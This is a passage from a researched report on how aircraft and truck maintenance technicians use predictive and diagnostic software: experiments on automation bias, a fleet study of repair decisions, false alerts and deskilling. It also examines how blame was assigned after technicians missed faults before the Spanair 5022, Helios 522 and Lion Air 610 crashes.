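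Better software also gives technicians less practice at catching its mistakes. A technician who handles 200 diagnoses a year would see about ten wrong ones if the software were 95 per cent accurate. At 99.5 per cent, there would be about one, and the technician might never learn of it unless the repair shop reported back. In the spacecraft experiments, a single early failure made students much more likely to catch the next, which suggests that exposure to errors could help technicians too. An organisation could include wrong rankings in its training exercises and tell technicians about real ones when it finds them.

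### From pilots, clinicians and students to technicians

The percentages in these experiments don't apply directly to hangar work. Pilots with an engine fire must act at once, so a technician with time to run another test would probably catch more errors than the pilots did.

Doctors in the experiments worked from written cases or short conversations and could not order a scan. Technicians have an advantage because they can measure a resistance, or swap a part and watch what happens. But they can't count on the clear evidence that students had in the spacecraft simulation, where the readings always contradicted the wrong diagnosis. A chafed wire may give normal readings for hours, so a technician can check carefully and still find no fault.

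The students lacked a technician's knowledge of how machines fail and had no licence to lose. The radiologists' results suggest that expertise would reduce errors but not eliminate them. However, Jovchevski and colleagues note a 1998 study in which experienced pilots were more prone to errors of omission than inexperienced ones, so experience may not protect against a missed alert. People might also check more carefully if they expect to have to justify a decision, and other experiments have tested this by varying whom they hold accountable.

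Errors were also far more common in the experiments than they would be with a good diagnostic system. They were planted in 17 per cent of the Toronto trials and in half of the cases for some of the Pakistani doctors. People who see an error every few minutes may stay more alert than people who see one every few months. In the second spacecraft experiment, participants made no more mistakes after 20 correct diagnoses than after 5, but this was over only two hours of work.

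Some trained people follow wrong advice that they had the means to reject, some of them after looking at the evidence against it. This basic pattern recurs in very different jobs, so it seems likely to apply to technicians too. An investigator should therefore not treat a missed error as proof that the technician was careless, and a manager should not count the technician's review as a safeguard without measuring what it catches.

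None of these experiments tested licensed aircraft technicians on real faults, although a test like that would be fairly simple to run. An organisation could put a damaged wire into a training rig, give technicians a ranking that wrongly names the sensor, and vary whether they have an hour or a whole shift and whether they have the jacks needed to move the gear. If most technicians found the wire when they had the time and the jacks, and few found it when they didn't, that would be good evidence about which releases a technician really controls.

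## What happens when predictive systems enter workshops

Laboratory experiments last a few hours and mistakes in them cost nothing, but studies of technicians at work can follow them for months, in workshops where alerts compete with other jobs and repairs cost money. The most detailed workplace study, Harris and Yellen's *Decision-Making with Machine Prediction* (2024), covers several hundred truck technicians at an American company that makes consumer goods and delivers them in its own trucks. In March 2020 the company bought PredictFix (a pseudonym), software that predicts engine breakdowns.

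### Before and after the alerts

A heavy-duty truck produces about 4,000 sensor readings and 10 fault codes a day. A typical technician looks after 30 to 60 trucks and can't read all of this data. When PredictFix calculates that a component is likely to fail, it issues an alert that names the problem, such as engine overheating or a coolant leak, and rates its severity as high or medium. Fleet managers decided which kinds of alert are rated high.

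The software generates alerts by applying a fixed formula to readings and codes that technicians could already see, so someone with unlimited time could reach the same conclusion. It doesn't recommend a repair, so the technician still has to weigh the risk against the cost.

Harris and Yellen compared the last six months before the software, September 2019 to March 2020, with March 2021 to November 2022, leaving out the software's first year. They had weekly data on about 700 trucks and counted only engine repairs that technicians chose to do, not scheduled maintenance.

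In an average week, technicians repaired 10.5 per cent of the trucks. The researchers trained a model to imitate PredictFix and ran it on data from before the software was introduced, to see how technicians had treated the same warning signs without alerts. In weeks when the software would have issued a high-severity alert, technicians were 8.3 percentage points more likely to do a repair than in the week before. With the software in use, the increase was 26.3 points. The difference, 18.0 points, is the estimated effect of the alert. Technicians still did a repair in only 36.6 per cent of the weeks with a high-severity alert.

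The study also estimated how well technicians judged risk, based on the repairs they chose to do. It used the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a technician considers a truck that is about to break down riskier than one that isn't. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect judgement scores 1. Technicians scored 0.598 without the software and 0.704 with it. A machine-learning model that used all the data scored 0.779, so the alerts closed a little over half of the gap between the technicians and the model.

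### Why breakdowns did not fall

Trucks still broke down about as often as before, in roughly 1.5 per cent of weeks, and technicians did about as many repairs. Harris and Yellen think the pandemic hid the benefit. The average repair cost $128 (about 21 per cent) more in the later period, and workshops had more unfinished jobs per truck. When repairs cost more, it makes sense to do fewer and accept more breakdowns.

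To separate this from the effect of the software, they modelled each decision as a comparison. In its simplest form, a repair is worth doing if:

chance of a breakdown × cost of a breakdown > cost of the repair

For example, a $600 repair that prevents a $5,000 breakdown is worthwhile if the chance of a breakdown is above 12 per cent. The full model also includes the effect of a repair now on later weeks. The researchers then simulated technicians with and without the software, with repair costs held at pre-pandemic levels. The software saved $240 per truck per year if a breakdown cost $5,000 and $480 if it cost $10,000, a range that people at the company considered reasonable. With a $5,000 breakdown cost, a technician who knew the true risk would have saved another $43, so the alerts achieved about 85 per cent of the possible saving.

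All of the saving came from repairs that technicians no longer did. Repair costs fell by about $300 per truck, while breakdown costs rose by about $60. Without the software, technicians sometimes greatly overestimated the risk and did expensive repairs that could have waited. Managers had bought PredictFix to find trucks that were about to fail, but it was more useful for identifying those at low risk.

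An extra $60 means about one more breakdown a year for every 83 trucks, or eight more in a fleet of 700. That is a good bargain for a company that delivers consumer goods. But if a breakdown cost more than five times what the technicians assumed, and they kept making the same decisions, the extra breakdowns would cancel the saving. A breakdown that injures someone could easily cost that much.

These savings come from a model, not from the company's accounts. The model assumes that a repair always prevents the breakdown and that technicians' estimates of risk are right on average. It also assumes that technicians know nothing about a truck's condition beyond what is in the data, which is doubtful, because they can hear a rattle or talk to the driver. The study had no comparison fleet without the software, so some of the improvement may come from changes in staff or another year of experience.

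The study is also getting old. An earlier version, a chapter by Harris in the 2023 doctoral thesis *Essays in Industrial Organization*, used a different estimation method and put the share of the possible saving at 79 per cent instead of 85. Harris (2025) still listed the study as a working paper in a July 2025 CV, and listed a follow-up on which workers benefit from AI as unfinished.

Suppliers now advertise much larger savings. Fleet Maintenance's *Trucking nears predictive maintenance inflection point* (2026) gives estimates of more than $3,300 per vehicle a year for one customer of Uptake, and nearly $2,000 per vehicle for Pitstop, another supplier. Pitstop's founder also cites an accuracy of more than 94 per cent. If that means the share of all predictions that were right, it isn't impressive, because trucks rarely break down. Software that never issued an alert would have been right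 in about 98.5 per cent of the truck-weeks in Harris and Yellen's data.

### When no alert becomes a reason not to inspect

If technicians save money by leaving trucks alone when there is no alert, the absence of an alert has become a reason not to inspect. How good a reason it is depends on how many breakdowns the software misses. In the truck study, a high-severity alert came before only 21.4 per cent of breakdowns, and 2.3 per cent of the weeks without a breakdown also had one. For 10,000 truck-weeks, that works out roughly as follows:

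| | Breakdown | No breakdown | Chance of a breakdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-severity alert | 32 | 227 | 12% |
| No high-severity alert | 118 | 9,623 | 1.2% |

The chance of a breakdown is 1.5 per cent overall, rising about eightfold to 12 per cent for trucks with an alert but falling only slightly, to 1.2 per cent, for those without one. The table slightly understates the software's performance, because technicians repaired some trucks before they could break down, and some of the 118 missed breakdowns may have had a medium-severity alert.

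If a breakdown would cost $5,000, a 1.2 per cent risk of it means an expected loss of $60, so a technician would be right not to do a $600 repair. If the breakdown would cost $50,000, the expected loss is $600, and the repair starts to make sense even without an alert. An inspection usually costs less than a repair, so it makes sense at a lower risk. On an aircraft, where a failure can kill people, the lack of an alert from software this incomplete would be a poor reason to skip an inspection.

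Predictive software can also protect technicians from blame. In a footnote, Harris and Yellen suggest that a technician without the software might do too many repairs for fear of criticism after a breakdown. With the software, the lack of an alert provides "cover". They offer this only as a possibility, but their results can't rule it out. Their model assumes that technicians read the truck's data only to judge its risk, not how much blame they would face. If the lack of an alert also made technicians less afraid of blame, that could appear in the model as better judgement.

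Whether technicians should be excused for missing a fault when the software raised no alert depends on who decided that the absence of an alert was good enough. If the maintenance organisation told them to rely on the software, knowing that it misses most breakdowns, the organisation should answer for that decision. Accountability is harder to assign if technicians gradually stopped inspecting without any instruction. Investigators can find an ignored alert in the log, but there is no record of an inspection that technicians have stopped doing. Managers could prevent this by listing the parts that technicians must inspect even without an alert, and by tracking how often technicians inspect anything on their own initiative.

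Confident predictions may also make people less careful when they do check. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, found that participants in an online fact-checking experiment put in less effort when the AI system's prediction was confident. They also generally gave the predictions too little weight, partly because they were overconfident about their own information. Technicians might likewise check less and still undervalue the alerts, although fact-checking is very different from engine repair.

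### How false alerts affect technicians

A technician with 45 trucks like those in the study would see about one high-severity alert a week. Only about one in eight would precede a breakdown, so a useful warning would arrive roughly every seven weeks, and there would be about a one-in-four chance that none of any ten alerts in a row preceded a breakdown. A truck would also break down without such an alert about every two weeks. The software's high-severity alerts are close to the best that anyone could produce from the data, but the technician could easily conclude that it doesn't work.

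Predictive systems are certainly better than fault codes. The median truck in the study produced 136 codes a month. Technicians could not have investigated them all, and they said that an extremely high proportion were false alarms.

A technician who ignores an alert may still trust the system. If an alert means a 12 per cent chance of a breakdown, and a repair is worthwhile only when the chance is higher than that, a technician can reasonably wait when parts are expensive or the workshop is full. The repair figures alone don't show whether technicians waited for such reasons or weren't paying attention. They also treat the 20 months with the software as a single period, so they don't show whether technicians responded less as false alerts accumulated.

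Sindewald and colleagues, the Boeing engineers, warn that a supplier that never retires obsolete alerts risks fatigue and distrust among its customers. They base this on professional experience rather than measurement, and add that companies often measure an alert's performance too early or not at all. A falling acceptance rate doesn't necessarily mean an alert is bad, because technicians may reject a good alert when the part is out of stock. Aviation maintenance companies are now adapting their strategies to balance accuracy and risk, according to Aviation Week's *False Alerts Test Trust In Predictive Maintenance Systems*.

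Suppliers can't simply remove the false alerts, because they would lose real ones as well. *From Noisy Telemetry to Actionable Warnings* (2026) shows how steep this trade-off can be for software that predicts processor failures in computing clusters. For one type of fault, a method caught every faulty case but also raised 121 false alerts. Its precision was 4.7 per cent, which implies about six real faults among 127 warnings. For another fault, the researchers removed a rule that a warning sign must persist before it triggers an alert. Recall rose from 42 to 69 per cent, but precision, judging by the reported combined scores, fell from about 61 to 29 per cent.

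*Agent-based Condition Monitoring Assistance with Multimodal Industrial Database Retrieval Augmented Generation* (2025) identifies sensor and cable faults as the main cause of false alarms in industrial monitoring. A factory technician who has traced several alarms to a bad cable may reasonably assume that the next one is also just a wiring fault. On the Dash 8, however, a broken sensor wire was enough to jam the nose gear. Technicians who move between machines, or between systems on one aircraft, need to know where a wiring fault is dangerous rather than just a nuisance.

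### Sound parts on the repair bench

A false or misdirected alert can also lead a technician to remove a part that works. *CAMB* (2025), a test of language models on civil aviation maintenance, includes a typical case without AI. A crew reported that the weather radar showed heavy cloud in a clear sky. Technicians replaced the control panel and the transceiver, both of which were working, and the next crew reported the same problem. At the following stop, technicians found burn marks where the antenna met its drive unit. They replaced both, and the fault did not return.

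Predictive software could reduce unnecessary transceiver removals if it ranked the antenna first, or increase them if it had learned from records in which technicians usually changed the transceiver. The rate of "no fault found" was already high before machine learning. Harris and Yellen don't report what technicians found when they opened an engine after an alert, so their study can't show whether the rate rose or fell.

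Predictive alerts make "no fault found" harder to interpret. If a technician removes a part before it fails, the part may still pass its bench test. The shop would then report no fault, and the supplier might count the alert as false. Removing the part also prevents the breakdown that would have shown the alert was right. To tell correct alerts from false ones, the shop has to check for early wear, such as the start of a tear in a valve seal, as well as test whether the part still works.

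An unnecessary repair in the truck study is also different from a removal with no fault found. A repair counts as unnecessary in the model when the risk was too low to justify the cost, even if the replaced part was worn. Investigators also should not treat a sound part as proof that removing it was a bad decision. On an aircraft, replacing a part that has a one-in-five chance of being faulty may be sensible if nobody can test it overnight.

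### Do technicians lose the skill to diagnose?

A technician can overrule a diagnostic system only if they have another way to judge the machine's condition. Technicians who rarely diagnose faults without the software may lose that ability, but there is little evidence from maintenance. NLR's *Next Generation Aircraft and the possible risks for Maintenance* (2017) drew on workshops with 43 maintenance instructors and interviews with 12 licensed mechanics. Six of the mechanics worked for the Dutch armed forces and had moved from the Lynx helicopter to the newer NH-90. The other six worked for KLM and had moved from the Boeing 737 to the 787.

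The mechanics liked the automated fault-finding and trusted its results. However, they said it sometimes failed to give the right answer when several things went wrong together, because its rules covered only the combinations its designers had foreseen. The report lists skill decay among the risks of automation, but bases this on opinion and on research from other fields. Nobody tested the mechanics' fault-finding before and after they changed aircraft.

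The older research that NLR reviews is mixed on how quickly fault-finding skills fade. Complex mental skills fade faster than complex physical ones, so a technician might still fit a sensor correctly long after losing the ability to work out whether it is at fault. But skills that need active thought last longer than fixed procedures, and fault-finding without software needs a lot of thought. Refresher training slows the decay. NLR recommends that technicians practise on unexpected faults without the complete manual, so that they have to reason from how the system works.

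Medical studies have measured skill loss directly, with conflicting results. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study by Budzyń and colleagues of doctors who routinely used AI to find growths in the bowel. Before the AI was introduced, the doctors found an adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4 per cent of examinations. After it was introduced, they found one in 22.4 per cent of the examinations they did without it. Something else may have changed between the two periods, and the review treats the result as a signal that needs confirmation.

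A larger study found no loss of skill. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The table shows how often the doctors found at least one growth of 5 millimetres or more.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
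|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The AI helped the inexperienced doctors while they had it. After its removal, neither group differed significantly from where it started, once the researchers had adjusted for differences between individual doctors. The margin of error for the experienced doctors includes a fall to about 23 per cent, so the study doesn't rule out a moderate loss. Each doctor also did only 69 to 312 examinations with the AI, and three of the inexperienced doctors did 25 or fewer after its removal.

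Technicians could fare better or worse than these doctors. Doctors who use the AI still search the same images, so they keep practising. But a technician who starts from a ranked list may never work out the possible causes independently, the part of the job that matters most when the list is wrong. The truck study can't settle this because the company never removed the software. Technicians scored 0.704 with alerts, and without them they might now score above or below the original 0.598.

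A company could test how well its technicians manage without the system's help by copying the Norwegian design. Where a breakdown costs only money, the company could hide the alerts for some trucks for a few months. For aircraft, it would be safer to give technicians past cases with the ranking removed and repeat the exercise each year.

### Overruling an alert and overruling its absence

Technicians in the truck study often declined to act on an alert, so they were still willing to overrule the software when it reported a problem. Insisting on an inspection when there has been no alert is harder. The technician has to notice something in the raw readings or on the machine, which takes the skill they now practise least, and then justify the delay to a manager who can see no alert on the screen. A temperature that has been creeping up for three weeks is a good argument for an inspection, but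 a technician with only a vague suspicion will probably give way.

Skill loss weakens the claim that a technician who signs for a repair has a real power to refuse. If an employer introduced the software, stopped giving technicians faults to diagnose without it and gave them no other practice, it should be held at least partly responsible when they miss an error. Technicians keep some responsibility, because they can often tell when they are out of practice. A technician who knows they can no longer diagnose a system without the software should ask for help before signing for a repair based on its diagnosis.

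## Who was blamed after faults were missed in three air accidents

These three accidents show how investigators, prosecutors and courts have assigned blame when a technician released an aircraft that still had a fault shortly before it crashed. None of the accidents involved machine-learning diagnosis.

### Spanair 5022: a hot probe and a silent alarm

On 20 August 2008 a Spanair MD-82 stalled just after take-off from Madrid, killing 154 of the 172 people on board. The pilots had not extended the flaps and slats, the wing surfaces that give extra lift at low speed, and the alarm that should have warned them did not sound. The official report by Spain's civil aviation accident commission (CIAIAC), *Accident involving a McDonnell Douglas DC-9-82 (MD-82) aircraft, registration EC-HFP*, attributes the crash mainly to the crew, who skipped or rushed the checks that would have revealed the mistake.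 It lists the silent alarm as a contributing factor.

An hour before the crash, the crew had abandoned a first attempt to depart because a probe that measures the outside air temperature was reading 104°C. The probe's heater, which keeps ice off it in flight, had come on while the aircraft was on the ground.

Two technicians met the aircraft at its stand. One confirmed that the heater was drawing current and consulted the minimum equipment list, which lists what may be out of order when an aircraft departs. Item 30.8 allowed a flight with the probe heater inoperative if no icing was forecast, but required a repair within ten days. The August afternoon was clear and about 28°C. With his shift manager's agreement over the radio, the technician pulled the heater's circuit breaker, recorded the deferred repair and released the aircraft. The captain accepted it.

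The probe heater and the take-off alarm share a relay, R2-5, which switches four systems according to whether the aircraft is on the ground or in the air. On the ground, the relay should turn the heater off and enable the alarm. If it stayed in its "air" position, the probe would heat up and the alarm would be disabled. The crew would see the high temperature but have no cockpit indication that the alarm was disabled.

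American investigators tested this on a similar aircraft, an MD-88. When they disconnected the relay's power, the temperature reading rose and the alarm failed. When they also opened the heater's circuit breaker, the temperature reading stayed normal but the alarm still failed. Opening the breaker alone left the alarm working. The technician in Madrid therefore did not disable the alarm, but he may have removed the only visible symptom of the fault that disabled it.

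### Six warnings in three days

The flight data recorder showed that the probe had overheated on the ground six times in three days.

| Date and place | What the crew did | What technicians did |
|---|---|---|
| 18 August, Madrid | Took off, no log entry | Nothing, as they had no report |
| 19 August, Barcelona | Took off, no log entry | Nothing, as they had no report |
| 19 August, Granada | Took off, no log entry | Nothing, as they had no report |
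| 19 August, Barcelona | Took off, logged it after landing | Reset and tested the system in Madrid, found no fault |
| 19 August, Madrid | Took off, logged it after landing | Ran the manual's test overnight in Barcelona, found no fault |
| 20 August, Madrid | Returned to the stand | Pulled the breaker and released the aircraft |

The fault was intermittent, and the probe was behaving normally when the two technicians checked it on 19 August and found nothing wrong. The first did much of his test from memory. The second followed the manual and noticed the earlier entry in the log, but told investigators that he had not given it much thought. Neither searched Spanair's maintenance database, which contained a similar case from May 2008. Technicians had also pulled the breaker and deferred the repair then, but the company later took the aircraft off the schedule to avoid delays. This gave technicians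 time to replace the relay, and the fault disappeared.

Under Spanair's internal rule, a defect counted as repetitive after three occurrences in seven days. The aircraft's log showed a third occurrence only on the day of the accident. If every crew had reported what it saw, the third report would have come from Granada at midday on 19 August, more than a day before the crash. A rule like this, or software that searches for repeat entries, can count only faults that people write down.

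Boeing, which had taken over responsibility for the MD-82 from its original manufacturer, knew much more about the fault than anyone at Spanair. Between 2000 and 2008 it had received 103 reports of abnormal probe temperatures, and airlines had resolved 72 of them by replacing the relay, in one case along with the probe. A ranking of likely causes based on those reports would have put the relay first, at about 70 per cent.

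Even that would not have guaranteed a repair. In September 2006 another Spanair aircraft had the same symptom. Technicians replaced the relay, which seemed to solve the problem, but the probe overheated again before the next flight. The cause was a short circuit between two wires in the nose wheel well, so the most likely part was not the faulty one, as in the sensor case.

### What the technician was allowed to do

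The manufacturer's maintenance manual had a fault-finding procedure for a heater that failed to work in flight, but none for a heater that came on when the aircraft was on the ground. Boeing argued that technicians could work out the cause from the wiring diagrams, which show that the relay controls the heater. CIAIAC replied that the fault met Boeing's own criteria for a dedicated procedure, and recommended that regulators require one.

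Experts also disagreed about whether item 30.8 applied. The heater was working, but at the wrong time. The FAA, Boeing and Spain's aviation safety agency held that it was not "inoperative" because it still produced heat. CIAIAC considered it reasonable to call the heater inoperative, because its purpose is to heat the probe in flight, not on the ground. Some experts at EASA agreed with CIAIAC. The technician had to decide this on the tarmac while passengers waited in a hot cabin.

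EASA and the Spanish agency also disagreed about whether the technician should have looked for the cause before using the list. EU rules let an airline go straight to the list, and EASA saw no clear safety benefit in requiring a diagnosis first. The Spanish agency thought technicians should find the source of the fault first. Spanair's procedures also told technicians to locate the fault and try to fix it, so the technician seems to have broken his employer's rules but not the law.

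He was not unusual in this. CIAIAC examined six months of the aircraft's log and found that about 76 per cent of the maintenance entries did not cite the relevant instructions. Spanair's maintenance chief at Madrid told investigators he thought it was normal not to open the maintenance manual during such a job, because consulting it in the office would have meant taking the aircraft out of service.

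However, the technician had an easier alternative than many people in his position, because Spanair had another aircraft available and had already authorised switching to it. He also said that the company had never set him a time limit for fixing a fault. The log in the cockpit contained two similar reports from the previous day, but he did not read them.

Somebody could also have tested the alarm. After a similar crash in Detroit in 1987, in which the alarm had no power, the manufacturer recommended that airlines check it before every flight. Three of the five other European airlines that CIAIAC studied did this. CIAIAC recommended adding a check of the alarm to the list's entries on the probe and its heater. With that check, the technician would have learned what he needed to know without tracing the wiring.

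### What the relay could prove

Investigators recovered the relay from the wreckage, and laboratory staff examined it three times. In June 2009, it got hotter than a new relay would, and two contacts in the heater section opened when they should have stayed closed. The crash might have caused this damage. In October 2010, after the investigators opened the casing and removed stray pieces of wire, the relay worked within its specifications. It also passed in March 2011 in a heated chamber at 40 to 70°C.

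That last examination also found that two contacts in the heater section had melted, stuck together and later come apart. While stuck, they would have kept the heater on when the aircraft was on the ground, but nobody could tell whether they had separated before, during or after the crash. They would not necessarily have silenced the alarm, because the relay's other contacts kept working when investigators clamped the heater contacts together in an earlier test.

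CIAIAC concluded that it could not reliably establish why the alarm failed. It noted that technicians could have found and repaired the heater fault and still left the alarm broken.

Records from other aircraft still make the relay a plausible cause. Boeing knew of six cases in which a hot probe and a failed alarm test occurred together, and replacing the relay had fixed the problem in four of them. In July 2009 the crew of another MD-80-series aircraft saw the temperature rise, remembered the accident and tested the alarm, which failed. They checked the flaps and took off anyway. Technicians later replaced the relay, and the aircraft had no further high readings.

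### The charges and the court's reasons

On 12 December 2011 the investigating judge at Madrid's Juzgado de Instrucción nº 11 decided that the criminal case should continue against the technician who had released the aircraft and his shift manager, for 154 counts of negligent homicide and 18 of negligent injury. The judge also regarded the pilots' conduct as plainly negligent and decisive, but their deaths had ended any criminal liability. That left only the maintenance staff to prosecute for the last decisions before the flight.

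The judge reasoned that the crash would not have happened if the technician had not wrongly released the aircraft. The failed alarm and the pilots' omissions came later, but the judge considered them part of the risk that the release had created or increased. The two men appealed, and the public prosecutor opposed their appeal.

Section 15 of the Audiencia Provincial de Madrid, the provincial court, closed the case against both men on 19 September 2012. It gave its reasons in one order and summarised them in another of the same date, Audiencia Provincial de Madrid's *Auto nº 616/12* (2012), which dealt with Spanair's managers and with airport officials. The court did not find that the technician and the shift manager had acted properly. It said that there were well-founded signs of negligence, but no sufficient link between that negligence and the deaths:

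- Nothing indicated that cutting power to the heater had affected the alarm.
- Nothing indicated that investigating the heater would have prevented the alarm's failure "with a degree of probability bordering on certainty", the standard that Spanish law applies to a failure to act.
- The defendants did not have to prove that a proper investigation would have made no difference, because that would reverse the presumption of innocence.

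The technical evidence greatly limited the case the prosecution could make. CIAIAC and a separate panel of court-appointed experts agreed that nobody had shown that the relay failed. An expert for the victims' association had been almost certain that the relay would fail in the heated chamber. He kept to his opinion even after the relay worked there, and the court gave that opinion little weight.

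The standard of proof mattered a great deal. Four out of six is a tiny sample, and the relay's later test results count against it, but a court that asked only what was more likely than not might at least have found the question difficult. Those figures could not establish near certainty. The same problem would arise with software that ranks possible causes. If the correct repair had a 70 per cent chance of preventing an accident, a technician who negligently failed to do it could escape conviction under a test of near certainty, even though the omission made the accident much more likely.

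The victims' association also wanted the court to pursue three maintenance managers and the manager of Spanair's quality system, arguing that they should have noticed the repeated fault and told technicians how to handle it. The Audiencia Provincial refused because the case against the managers depended on the technician's handling of the heater, and it found no causal link between that and the accident. The court added that the fault was extremely rare and that the technician had used his own judgement, even improvising somewhat, so his managers were not responsible for how he treated it.

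This last argument is less convincing as a judgement about accountability. Technicians improvise when their employer has given them no procedure, and only someone who could see the whole fleet's records could have written one. The court had to decide whether the managers had committed a crime, not whether they owed anyone an explanation.

Bernal Marsallá, the prosecutor who attended the scene, writes in *Planteamiento de los procesos penales derivados de grandes catástrofes* that he could see the real cause when he listened to the cockpit recording a few days after the crash. He describes the pilots' responsibility as clear from the start. The investigation still took about four years because the court also had to rule other causes in or out. CIAIAC took almost three of those years to finish its report, and Bernal Marsallá complains that less rigorous reports from the parties had too much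 influence in the meantime.

### Helios 522: a selector in the wrong position

Helios Airways flight 522, a Boeing 737, left Larnaca in Cyprus for Athens on 14 August 2005 and crashed near the village of Grammatiko in Greece, killing all 121 people on board. The Greek accident investigators concluded that nothing important had broken on the aircraft, whereas in the Spanair case nobody could establish what had broken.

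The previous crew had reported a problem with a rear door. Early that morning an engineer tested the cabin for air leaks by pressurising the aircraft on the ground, which involves switching the pressurisation selector from automatic to manual. Greek investigators concluded in 2006 that the selector was still in manual at take-off, so the cabin did not pressurise as the aircraft climbed. A warning horn went off, but it sounded the same as the take-off configuration alarm, and the pilots misunderstood it. They lost consciousness from lack of oxygen, and the aircraft flew on under autopilot until it ran out of fuel.

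The investigators listed the failure to return the selector to automatic as a contributing factor. The direct causes they listed included the pilots' failure to notice the selector's position during three sets of checks and to recognise the warnings. They also criticised the airline's management, the Cypriot regulator's oversight and Boeing's response to earlier pressurisation incidents.

In 2012 a Greek court convicted the engineer, the airline's managing director, its flight operations manager and its chief pilot of manslaughter. The engineer received a ten-year sentence. Techlog's *Helios. This could happen to any one of us* (2013), an article in a magazine for licensed aircraft engineers that openly takes his side, gives the fullest account of what happened to him next. It reports that the Greek appeal court acquitted him because the flight crew should have noticed the position of a single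 cockpit switch. The other three lost their appeals and, when the article appeared, faced long prison terms unless a final appeal succeeded.

According to the magazine, the appeal court reasoned that the engineer's mistake, if he made one, mattered only because later checks failed, and that the pilots were responsible for those checks. The court's reasoning is the opposite of what the moral crumple zone would predict for maintenance staff. The Spanish investigating judge had rejected much the same argument for the technician in Madrid.

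This argument is also uncomfortable for anyone who relies on several layers of checking. If a later check always excuses an earlier mistake, the person who makes the mistake never has to answer for it. The argument makes more sense when the later check is simple and reliable. Pilots can see a selector on the panel in front of them, but the Spanair crew had no indication that their alarm wasn't working.

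The engineer's defenders deny that he left the selector in manual. According to Techlog, a Canadian company hired by the defence examined the filaments of an indicator light and other evidence, and concluded that the selector could not have been in manual at impact. The magazine says the Greek investigators rejected this report because it would have delayed their own. The investigators should have answered the finding, but the aircraft crashed almost three hours after take-off, so the selector's position at impact does not establish its position at take-off.

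The magazine's account of how prosecutors used the accident report is better supported. Under international rules, such investigations exist to prevent accidents, not to apportion blame, but the magazine says the Greek prosecution built almost its whole case on the report. Bernal Marsallá likewise calls CIAIAC's work the main source of evidence in the Spanish case. A technician who speaks openly to safety investigators, as a just culture encourages, may therefore be providing evidence for his own prosecution.

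The engineer was acquitted, but not until more than seven years after the crash. He had faced charges in Greece and Cyprus at the same time, although Cyprus eventually dropped its case. Techlog reports that his defence cost over three million euros, which the airline's insurer paid only after the defence team threatened to sue.

### Lion Air 610: the right diagnosis and a faulty new part

Lion Air flight 610, a Boeing 737 MAX, crashed into the sea shortly after leaving Jakarta on 29 October 2018, killing all 189 people on board. Of the three accidents, this one is the closest to the problems of computerised fault-finding, because technicians relied on messages from an onboard system and one important message was missing. Indonesia's National Transportation Safety Committee (KNKT) traced the sequence of events in its final report of October 2019.

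From 26 October, flags on the captain's display showed that speed and altitude information was unavailable. Technicians tested the system and returned the aircraft to service, but the flags came back. On 28 October a technician in Denpasar, Bali, replaced the left angle-of-attack sensor, a small vane that measures the angle at which air meets the aircraft. This was probably the right diagnosis, because a later examination found an intermittent break in a fine wire inside the old sensor.

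The replacement sensor read 21 degrees too high because a repair shop in Florida, Xtra Aerospace, had calibrated it wrongly. The maintenance manual required a test after installation that should have exposed such a large error. A technician without the special test fixture could do the test by moving the vane by hand to its highest, middle and lowest positions and comparing the angle shown by an onboard computer with the expected value each time.

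The technician recorded that the test had gone well but did not record the readings. KNKT did not accept the photographs offered as evidence of the readings and could not establish that anyone had done the test properly.

On the next flight, to Jakarta, the false angle set off a stall warning that shook the captain's control column throughout. It also triggered MCAS, software that relied on this one sensor and pushed the nose down when the angle appeared too steep. The crew regained control by switching off the electric trim motor, and continued the flight. In the log they reported that the two sides' airspeed and altitude readings disagreed and that a warning light had come on for the system that gives the controls their feel. They did not mention the shaking column or switching off the trim motor.

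Another message, "AOA DISAGREE", would have pointed directly to the angle-of-attack sensors. Boeing had intended it to be standard, but the software displayed it only on aircraft with an optional indicator, which Lion Air had not bought. The aircraft's computers use the angle of attack to correct airspeed and altitude, so one bad sensor had made several other systems look faulty. The technician in Jakarta, who saw only these secondary faults, flushed the air-pressure units and cleaned an electrical connector, and the ground tests passed. The aircraft took off the next morning with the same sensor, and this time the crew could not keep control.

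### Contributing factors and legal consequences

KNKT listed nine contributing factors. Several concerned Boeing's design of MCAS and its assumptions about how pilots would respond. Others involved the repair shop, the installation test, the incomplete log entry and the crew's difficulty managing so many alerts at once. The legal consequences did not closely match these findings.

| Party | What KNKT found | What followed |
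|---|---|---|
| Boeing | MCAS relied on one sensor, pilots had no guidance on it, and the disagreement alert did not work | A US criminal charge in 2021, settled for over $2.5 billion and dismissed in 2025 |
| Xtra Aerospace | Calibrated the sensor wrongly and did not detect the error | The FAA revoked its repair certificate in 2019 |
| Technician in Denpasar | No proof of a proper installation test | No known criminal charge |
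| Crew of the previous flight | Left the stall warning and the trim switches out of the log | No known criminal charge |
| Technician in Jakarta | Lacked the information needed to identify the sensor | Suspended within days of the crash |

American prosecutors charged Boeing with conspiracy to defraud the United States over what it had told the FAA about MCAS, not over the design or the missing alert. They also charged one individual, Boeing's former chief technical pilot for the 737 MAX, and a jury acquitted him in 2022. Boeing, the supplier, paid far more than anyone else, but no court decided who was responsible for relying on a single sensor.

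Indonesia's transport ministry acted much faster. Within days it suspended Lion Air's maintenance director, its fleet maintenance manager and the engineer who had released the aircraft for its last flight. A temporary suspension can be a reasonable precaution during an investigation, but when the ministry suspended the engineer who had signed the latest release, no one yet knew about the calibration error or the missing alert.

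### What each technician could have known

The technician in Denpasar had the best opportunity to find the fault. The manual included a quick test whose reading anyone could compare with the correct value, so the technician could have seen a 21-degree error without understanding MCAS or suspecting the repair shop. Skipping or misreading the test would have been a lapse within the technician's control. The technician would have an excuse if they did the test carefully and the equipment gave a normal reading, but without recorded values there is no way to tell.

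If the Greek investigators were right about the selector, the Helios engineer could also have known what mattered, because he had moved the selector himself. Putting it back needed no diagnosis. He could reasonably expect the pilots to check it too, which reduces his share of the blame but doesn't remove his duty to leave the cockpit as he found it.

The technician in Madrid could have learned in a minute, from the cockpit log, that this was the third report of the fault in two days. With more time and the wiring diagrams, he could have identified the relay as a possible cause. He had no reason to know that the alarm had failed, because no manual told him to test it and no light indicated the failure. He told investigators that he never suspected a connection between the fault and the alarm. It is fair to criticise him for treating a recurring fault as a new one, but much harder to blame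 him for the 154 deaths.

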